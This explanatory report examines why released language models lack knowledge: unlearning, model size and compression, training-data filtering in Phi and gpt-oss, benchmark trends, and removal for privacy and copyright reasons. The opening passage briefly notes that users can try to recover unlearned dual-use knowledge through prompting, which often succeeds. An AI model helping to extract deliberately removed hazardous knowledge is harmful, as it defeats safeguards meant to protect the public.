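Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer would offer the unlearned version to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can't alter the weights, so this plan avoids the worst of the weaknesses found since. Customers can still try to recover the removed knowledge with prompts, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that unlearning would stop only a minority of determined attempts.

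Frontier developers have said little publicly to suggest that they have adopted the plan. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that companies currently limit access to dual-use capabilities "through classifiers and refusal training". This describes the industry in general, so there could be exceptions. Anthropic also says that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4o describes filtering before pretraining, and Moonshot's about Kimi K3.1 Pro describes leaving data out of later stages of training. Neither statement describes removing knowledge the model already had.

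Anthropic said it tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, but it hasn't published the method, which could have been unlearning. If it was, experiments on smaller models suggest that some of the ability could remain in the weights, although those experiments mostly tested facts rather than skills. Customers can't retrain Opus 4.7 or inspect its neurons to find out.

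## Model size, cost and product design as explanations

A released model can have large gaps in its knowledge for reasons unrelated to safety, even if its developer never ran a weapons filter or an unlearning procedure. Developers who make a model smaller accept that it will know fewer facts, usually without finding out which ones. They can also choose which facts to lose, for example by removing football results from the training text.

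### How many facts fit in the weights

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so picking Weghorst out of the 26-player Dutch squad takes just under five bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They drew these details at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate that each person's details contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They then trained small models on English biographies of these people and calculated how much the models had stored from the probabilities they gave to the correct details. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact,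 they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on random strings of tokens and measured how much better than chance each model could predict the strings it had seen. Random strings have no grammar to learn, and every memorised token counts towards the total. In the biographies, only the facts count, and the model also has to learn English and connect each detail to a name. That probably explains much of the difference. Morris and colleagues also trained for far longer; their largest models would have seen each string about 20,000 times by the time their memory was full. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels instead of random strings and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so none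 of these figures is universal.

They still allow a rough ceiling for a model with 7 billion parameters:

people stored = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per person

7 billion × 2 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for random strings | 3.6 | 529 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 294 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 147 million |
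| Biographies, 100 exposures, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 7 million |

For the experiment in the last row, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with junk text, which cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Web text is much more like that mixture than like a clean list of biographies. The loss almost disappeared for facts that appeared 1,000 times, so junk text mainly reduces the storage of rare facts.

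Real models seem to store well under the ceiling of 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion parameters could just hold at that rate. Yet the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which in principle had enough room, failed to store 23% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test. It also had to learn languages, code and reasoning from the same text, and many of the facts probably appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

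### Rare facts go first

A smaller model learns less from each exposure to a fact, as Chang and colleagues found, so it loses rare facts first. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) measured this effect across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On its 1,400 questions, which range from very well known to very obscure facts, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Even the largest model couldn't reliably name the field and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

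A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened.

At a fixed parameter count, newer models reason much better than older ones but recall hardly any more facts. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. On Li's factual questions, the rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a company replaces a large model with a newer, smaller one that reasons equally well, the new model will therefore probably recall fewer facts, even if both were trained on the same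 text.

### Why developers shrink their models

Larger models cost more to run for each answer, which adds up for a company with millions of users. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (December 2024) argued that this expense had reversed a long trend toward larger models. Parameter counts had grown from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

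Neither company had disclosed these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, two or three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which came between the two. Erdil's estimates of hardware costs suggested that only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could run that fast at that price, though his figure for GPT-4o's size could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

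Erdil gives several reasons for the reversal, none of which involves wanting a model to know less. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, which made it worthwhile to spend more on training a small model to save money on every later answer. Developers could also use distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. New research on scaling had shown that models should be smaller and trained on more text than developers had thought. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, so the cost of each token matters more. Developers could also use computing power to generate better training text instead of training a bigger model.

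Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Later estimates suggest that some are. Li puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion), though the ranges are wide enough that either could still be smaller than GPT-4. The consultancy Omdia, however, calculates that frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026).

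Li's estimates need particular care because the method infers a model's size from its factual score. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC found that an earlier version depended heavily on how it penalised wrong answers. In reply, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 2.6 to 7.8 trillion parameters under different settings and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The published version drops the penalty and reports ranges.

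A method that infers a model's size from its knowledge can't distinguish a small model from a large one that declines to answer or whose developer deliberately left facts out. The method puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about 236 billion parameters, far below its estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

The two approaches are also inconsistent for GPT-4o. Erdil estimated that it had a ninth of GPT-4's parameters, and at that size Li's curve predicts a score about 15 points below GPT-4's. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, only 3 points below GPT-4's 68.6%. It may have been bigger than Erdil estimated, or OpenAI may have trained it so thoroughly that it made better use of its weights. The mismatch may also just reflect the wide uncertainty in both methods.

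Developers can save money while preserving more of a model's knowledge with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Li found that the amount of knowledge in a model correlated more closely with its total number of parameters than with the number in use at once. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. These models stored less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size, but by a factor of only 1.3.

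Compressing a finished model can lose more knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 8, the models lost almost no capacity to store knowledge, but at 4 bits that capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. They tried only one compression method. Still, someone who runs a compressed copy of an open-weight model may find gaps in its knowledge that the original doesn't have.

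Small models have become good enough for many uses. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, according to Scientific American. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters had passed 60%, and the price of that level of performance had fallen from about $20 to 7 cents per million tokens.

### Football results and Phi-3

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) is unusually direct about removing facts to improve performance. Microsoft filtered its web text for pages that might improve the model's reasoning, and gives "the result of a game in premier league in a particular day" as an example of text to discard. Microsoft writes that such a result might be good training data for a frontier model, but that a small model needs its capacity for reasoning.

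This is pretraining data filtering, the same basic technique that OpenAI used against weapons knowledge in GPT-4o, but for a different purpose. Microsoft deliberately chose which kind of fact to filter out. In the same report, it says that Phi-3-mini "simply does not have the capacity to store too much 'factual knowledge'", as its low score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA shows. Microsoft accepted that loss but didn't choose which facts in the training data the model would fail to retain.

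Microsoft's own test results suggest that the choice of text mattered as well as the size:

| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA | GSM-8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 58.1% | 89.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 75.2% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 72.3% | 59.8% |

Mistral 7B did slightly better on trivia than Phi-3-medium, a model twice its size, and far worse at mathematics. Phi-3-small did worse on trivia than Phi-3-mini, although it has nearly twice as many parameters. Size alone can't explain either result. Microsoft trained Phi-3-medium on the same text as Phi-3-mini, so facts it had discarded to save room in the smallest model were also missing from a model almost four times as large. Microsoft acknowledges that this mix of training text may not have suited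 the larger model.

It is less clear that leaving out football results improved the models' reasoning. Microsoft compares its models with Meta's Llama 2 family, which differs in many other ways, and gives no results for a Phi-3 model trained on data that included the football results. The junk-text experiment makes the idea plausible, but it measured how many other facts a model could store, not how well it could reason.

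### Synthetic text and recall in Phi-4

For the next generation, Microsoft relied more on synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Synthetic exercises can teach methods of solving problems, but they contain only the facts that someone put into them. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares Phi-3-medium with a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test, and 4.9 points higher on a mathematics test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. When half the training text consisted of rewritten web pages, the TriviaQA loss shrank to 7.7 points.

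Abdin and colleagues responded by putting knowledge-heavy web pages back into the mixture, though fewer than they could have. In trials with smaller models, a mixture with more web text scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than the one they chose and matched its average across eight tests, but did worse at programming. A mixture with more synthetic text had a slightly better average than either but scored 3 points lower on TriviaQA than the chosen one. Microsoft knew roughly how much recall it was giving up and accepted the loss, but it did not single out any facts to remove.

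The finished Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, 56.1% to 50.6%. On SimpleQA it scored 3.0, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for Phi-3-medium. Outside observers later saw a similar profile in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Phi-4's SimpleQA score understates what it knows, because Abdin and colleagues trained it to decline when it didn't know an answer, which lowered the score. Before that training, it had scored higher than Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size that got 5.4. They consider the more cautious model better for users.

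Microsoft continued in the same direction in 2025. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the model's fine-tuning examples covered only science, mathematics, code and safety, and its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. Because these later stages left out general knowledge, they did nothing to fill the base model's gaps in it. Microsoft warns that the model can produce plausible-sounding information that is inaccurate or outdated.

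### A small model that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, has taken the idea behind Phi further. In a post that a commenter quotes under *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" and would look up information it lacked.

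The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that such a product would be attractive because it would be cheap to run. An assistant that handles someone's email will sometimes need background knowledge, but adding a short summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than using a model large enough to know the facts already. A model that ran on a phone without draining the battery could work all day at almost no cost. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* also says a search engine can make up for Phi-3-mini's weak memory. Its evidence is one demonstration, in which the model got a question about the Winter Olympics wrong from memory and right with search.

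The main objection, which Goedecke also gives, is that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. A model has to know enough to realise that it should search, to choose good search terms and to notice when a page is wrong. Someone who has never heard of Weghorst can still search for who scored a particular goal, but it is harder to look up a consideration that one doesn't know exists.

Phi-4 provides some evidence on both sides. Abdin and colleagues gave several models questions along with retrieved Wikipedia pages, some of them irrelevant. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Phi-4 scored 58.1, Qwen 2.5 of the same size 62.2 and GPT-4o 66.9. The gap between Phi-4 and GPT-4o was far smaller than on SimpleQA, so having the pages seems to make up for most of what Phi-4 lacks. The remaining gap is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o could have answered some questions from memory and is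 probably more capable in other ways. In ranking retrieved documents by relevance, Phi-4 beat Qwen 2.5 by 65.3 to 58.2 and equalled a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that answers many more trivia questions correctly. Weak recall evidently didn't stop Phi-4 from identifying relevant pages, which is easier than identifying true ones.

EleutherAI's test is a cleaner comparison because its filtered and unfiltered models differed mainly in their training data. The filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one when researchers gave it the right abstract. But neither this test nor Microsoft's required a model to work out what to search for.

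In a 2024 post reproduced by Simon Willison, Karpathy writes that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Large models would help rewrite that data to teach thinking with less trivia. Phi-4 fits this account well, since Microsoft used larger models to produce much of its training text. Developers may therefore need a large, knowledgeable model to train a small one that contains little knowledge.

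The largest models haven't followed the cognitive-core design so far. One reader of *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* doubted that training on the most obscure facts was worth the cost and was surprised that developers hadn't already stopped. On Li's questions, GPT-5 scored 75.8% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, with the clearest advantage on obscure facts, even though any of OpenAI's products could by then have looked those facts up.

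## What outsiders measured in released models

Newer models generally know more than older ones, which anyone with access to the models can check by asking closed-book questions. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 models from three companies could list challenges from several years.

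### Rising scores

Larger tests show the same trend. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues recorded scores of 34.4% for GPT-4o, 39.8% for GPT-4.1 and 51.6% for o3, OpenAI models listed in order of release. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise on the same test from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

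The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The model gets no tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Besides accuracy, the company publishes a net score that penalises wrong answers:

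net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Together, the two figures show roughly how often a model guessed wrong and how often it gave a partial answer or none:

| Model | Correct | Net score | Incorrect | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | −10 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (November 2025) | 36% | 5 | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026) | 61% | 37 | 24% | 15% |
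| Claude Fable 5 (summer 2026) | 65% | 43 | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025. GPT-5.5 later led with 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, before Fable 5 and Opus 5 overtook it. The newest figures are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised test, so the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is probably larger than the 14 points in the table. More guessing can explain little of this improvement, because the share of partial or missing answers fell by only about four points. Some of the answers in Fable's entries may come from another model, because the entries allow for a fallback when Fable's safeguards are triggered.

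These averages could still fail to show the removal of a narrow subject. A filter aimed at weapons knowledge would affect few questions about company law or programming languages, so a model could lose its weapons knowledge while its overall score rose.

### Later models with lower scores

Some models score lower than their predecessors. A lower score counts as a loss of knowledge only if neither model could search, both were equally willing to guess, and the newer model isn't smaller. The tests here exclude search. Differences in willingness to guess are a bigger problem.

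OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 17.3% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 23.0% for the older o4-mini. But GPT-5 mini attempted only 40.4% of the questions, while o4-mini attempted 96.5%. GPT-5 mini would have matched o4-mini's score if it had guessed correctly on about one in ten of the questions it declined.

Epoch AI runs its own version of the test by Haas and colleagues. When asked the plain question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. This cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested, and it withdrew the scores it had measured without the instruction.

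Li's test doesn't tell models to guess, and several Claude models scored lower on it than their predecessors. Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1%, compared with 54.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Anthropic's attempt to reduce the cyber skills of Opus 4.7 probably doesn't explain the Opus decline, because Li mostly asks about facts like founding years, places and the work of computer scientists, not about how to attack software. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, and the order of the models largely reversed under a mild penalty for wrong answers. But a penalty rewards caution, so it can't show what these models would have answered if they had guessed. Telling all three Opus versions to guess would be a better test.

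The scores of OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 75.8% on Li's questions and GPT-5.1 scored 68.7%. Later versions up to GPT-5.4 stayed between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.6%. GPT-5.1 may have scored lower than GPT-5 because it was more cautious. Jackson and colleagues list it among the better-calibrated models, whereas GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right.

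GPT-5.1 may also be smaller. Li compared the mistakes that pairs of models made on obscure facts, since models built on the same weights often give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rarely did, which suggests that OpenAI had trained a new model or substantially changed the old one. On Li's curve, each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, so a model about 2.8 times smaller than GPT-5 would score 7.1 points lower:

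10^(7.1 ÷ 15.9) ≈ 2.8

A modest reduction in size would be enough to explain the drop. Li's method can't confirm that GPT-5.1 is smaller, though, because it is only accurate to within a factor of about three, and OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

Other drops in score are too small to matter. GPT-5 scored 0.7 points below o3 on SimpleQA Verified, but it attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. Artificial Analysis recorded 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that could be chance. Where developers have published model sizes, as Microsoft did for Phi-3-medium and Phi-4, the scores are hard to compare because the newer model was trained not to answer when unsure. None of these drops passes all three checks, so none is good evidence that a developer released a model that knows less for its size than its predecessor.

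### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They are the most useful case for this question because OpenAI disclosed their sizes, said it had filtered their training text and published low scores for factual recall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these SimpleQA results, measured without web browsing:

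| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |

Both models answered almost every question, so caution can't explain these scores. The training cutoff can't explain them either, because it was June 2024, at least five months after every SimpleQA question had become answerable. The models may have stored some facts that they failed to recall. But both reason before answering, and in tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped models recall some facts they otherwise missed.

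The same models did well on reasoning tests. With reasoning set to high, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1% on a mathematics competition for strong school students and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The larger model scored 95.8% and 80.1%, and performed close to o4-mini in programming.

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collected early reactions from users who found the models strong in science and mathematics but lacking knowledge of much else. One wrote that gpt-oss-120b had less world knowledge than a good 32-billion-parameter model. Another, phil111, complained that both models lacked extremely popular information and that nearly all of the smaller one's correct SimpleQA answers were on science and academic subjects. That would be about 290 questions, few enough to sort by topic, but phil111 gave no breakdown.

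Some of these complaints may have been caused by faulty installations. One tester's score for gpt-oss-120b on an independent benchmark rose from 35.5% to 40.2% when he used a different hosting company. Other complaints may have been caused by refusals. A user who typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" found that the model would suggest many other songs to avoid naming the right one, but it sometimes completed a line, so it evidently had some of the lyrics in its weights. Neither problem affects the SimpleQA scores much, because OpenAI ran that test itself and the models rarely declined to answer.

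### Small size, sparse design and compression

OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models have less world knowledge and make up more answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b scores 6.7%, which is weak for its size but not uniquely so. According to phil111, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Mistral Small with 24 billion score between 10% and 12%. Microsoft reports lower scores for three models with 14 billion parameters: 7.6% for Phi-3-medium, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 and 3.0% for Phi-4.

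The two gpt-oss models give a rough estimate of how much size matters. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion, and their scores differ by 10.1 points, or about 13.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gpt-oss-20b would gain about 1.5 points if it were as large as the Gemma model, reaching 8.2%, so size alone explains less than half of the gap between those two models.

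Both models also use a sparse mixture-of-experts design. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has 32 experts in each layer and uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. If such models store about 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary ones of the same total size, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, gpt-oss-20b stores as much as an ordinary model with about 16 billion parameters. The expected gain from matching Gemma's size then doubles to about three points, which would bring its score to 9.7%, just below the range phil111 gives.

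OpenAI also compressed most of the gpt-oss weights to 4.25 bits each. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, compressing weights to 4 bits greatly reduced how much a model could store. OpenAI continued training the models in compressed form, which may have limited this loss, but compression could account for some of the remaining knowledge shortfall.

These calculations rest on two models and a user's figures for competing models, so they aren't conclusive. They suggest that deliberate removal isn't needed to explain gpt-oss-20b's overall SimpleQA score. The stronger reason to suspect the training text is the claim that the models know much less about films and music than about science.

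### What the filter can explain

The CBRN filters that OpenAI reused from GPT-4o targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, not film trivia. Very inaccurate filters could have removed trivia by accident, but GPT-4o's training text went through the same filters, and GPT-4o still scored 38.2% on SimpleQA, more than twice gpt-oss-120b's score.

Of the areas OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities, gpt-oss-120b did best in biology. It also nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. The strong biology results don't prove that OpenAI's filter failed, because OpenAI had trained some of the versions it tested further on biological risks and let them browse the web. Still, users found gaps in a different subject from the one OpenAI says it filtered.

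### What the mix of training text can explain

The model card describes the training text as focused on "STEM, coding, and general knowledge" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). If OpenAI used more scientific text and less writing about entertainment than other developers do, the training text would have mentioned each film or song less often.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a way to separate this from the effect of size. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with ordinary, non-sparse designs, the quality of the references roughly followed this formula:

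quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

P is the same for every topic, so a small model should be worse than a large one on all of them, though not by the same amount. If a model is unusually weak only in popular culture, that would suggest its training text contained less about that subject. The study tested academic references rather than trivia, so this is only an argument by analogy.

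It also isn't certain that gpt-oss knows more about science than about popular culture. Its best science results come from tests that reward reasoning, whereas questions about films mostly test recall. A model that reasoned well but remembered little about any subject would also look strong in science and weak in popular culture. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 16%, on questions drawn from professional and academic sources. This suggests that its poor recall extends well beyond entertainment.

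In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Sean Goedecke argues that OpenAI went further than changing the mix of training data and trained the models on heavily filtered or synthetic text. He compares them with Microsoft's Phi models, which also did well on benchmarks and poorly at recalling facts. He also notes that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work on Phi, joined OpenAI in late 2024.

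Goedecke suggests that OpenAI's motive was partly safety. A company can't correct an open-weight model after release, and many people will try to train away its restrictions, often for erotic role-play. A model trained on little objectionable text can reproduce less of it. He adds that OpenAI wanted to beat Chinese open-weight models on benchmarks without causing a scandal, and could accept weaknesses elsewhere because it makes its money from closed models.

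This is Goedecke's inference. He writes that he would "bet" on it, but that he has no inside knowledge and doesn't know who worked on gpt-oss. Bubeck's move shows that OpenAI had someone who knew how to train such models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained one. Goedecke also overstates the comparison when he describes the Phi models as trained only on synthetic data, since Microsoft included web pages in Phi-4's training text. By safety he mostly means avoiding embarrassing or offensive output, while the only safety filtering that OpenAI describes in detail concerns weapons.

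Some of the reactions that Mowshowitz collected suggested other motives. Two users suspected that OpenAI had used synthetic text to avoid copyright problems. Phil111 accused the company of deliberately stripping out general knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition, arguing that even OpenAI's small closed models contain vastly more. On SimpleQA, however, Wei and colleagues recorded 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini, only about two points more than gpt-oss-20b. Another user thought the models were close to the ideal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described, a very small model that reasons well and has almost no knowledge. OpenAI trained the models to use a browser, partly so that they could look up missing facts, but this doesn't show that it left those facts out on purpose.

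OpenAI has acknowledged using a filter in training gpt-oss and has measured a gap in factual recall, but no published evidence shows that the filter caused the gap. A version of gpt-oss-20b trained without the filter would be the most direct test, but OpenAI hasn't published results for one.

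## Removal for privacy, copyright and political reasons

Developers face legal pressure to keep some material out of their models, and Chinese developers also face political pressure. It is less clear that either kind of pressure has removed much knowledge from released models. A company can often resolve a complaint by deleting files or blocking answers, without changing the model's weights.

### Personal information

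Several developers say they filter personal information out of their training text. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 system card for o1, a reasoning model, that it filters its data to reduce personal information. Google's model card for Gemma describes automated filtering of certain personal and other sensitive data. Under either description, much personal information could remain. Weghorst's date of birth is legally personal information, and a developer who removed all such information would lose most biography, history and news. The filters probably target details such as home addresses and phone numbers.

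Google also checked the result for Gemma 3 by looking at passages the models had memorised, and found no personal information in them. This is encouraging evidence that the models don't copy personal information word for word, but a model can store a fact about someone without being able to reproduce the text it came from.

European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Deleting a page from the training text affects only models the company hasn't trained yet. For a finished model, the developer would have to retrain it or use unlearning, which often hides facts rather than removing them. OpenAI's privacy policy lets people ask the company to remove information about them from ChatGPT's output. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb,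 OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but not without blocking all other information about the person.

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer. When they asked who he was, ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted its text and showed an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

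Some users guessed that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT discussed "David de Rothschild" freely and failed only when writing the exact name "David Mayer". A separate program that checks the text against a list of names would produce that pattern, whereas removing knowledge of the man from the weights would not.

OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and fixed the fault. De Rothschild told the Guardian he had never asked for his name to be removed. OpenAI's explanation confirms that it has a tool for keeping names out of answers, but the explanation covers only David Mayer. Reporters looked for a reason for the other blocks. Zittrain and Turley are cited in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but another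 report in the AI Incident Database found that the names of other authors cited there caused no error. The name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, also caused no error.

The error message revealed this block. If ChatGPT had instead replied that it had no information about David Mayer, users would have had little reason to suspect that anything was being withheld.

### Books and song lyrics

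Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it. A developer could in principle remove a song's lyrics from a model but keep information about who wrote the song. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted verbatim or near-verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some language models. Courts now have to decide whether such a model contains a copy of the work.

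Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers concerns copies of books rather than models, so it doesn't answer that question. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. It may keep copies it made by scanning the same books. The destruction clause doesn't mention models, and the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) lists money as the only other relief.

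An author might argue that a model trained on a pirated book contains a copy derived from the pirated file. But Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. If so, destroying the files can't remove knowledge from those Claude models. The statement is Anthropic's own and doesn't cover models it never released, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the pirated books to train Claude.

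The authors gave up their claims over copying and training up to 25 August 2025, but kept the right to sue over anything Anthropic's models output. Anthropic therefore still has a legal reason to stop Claude from reciting books, which it could do with an output filter.

A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) recorded three appeals by early September. Two were from law firms and concerned fees. In the third, a class member objected to the size of the payments, the lawyers' fees and the exclusion of books without registered copyright. None of the appeals concerns what Anthropic's models contain. In November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments should go out in the week of the 23rd.

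A court in Munich came much closer to ordering removal from the weights. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA claimed that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled for GEMA. It found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when ChatGPT showed them to a user (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025).

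On that reasoning, an output filter isn't enough, because the unlawful copy is in the weights. But the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. OpenAI might be able to comply with the storage order by running its models in another country, without removing anything from them. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

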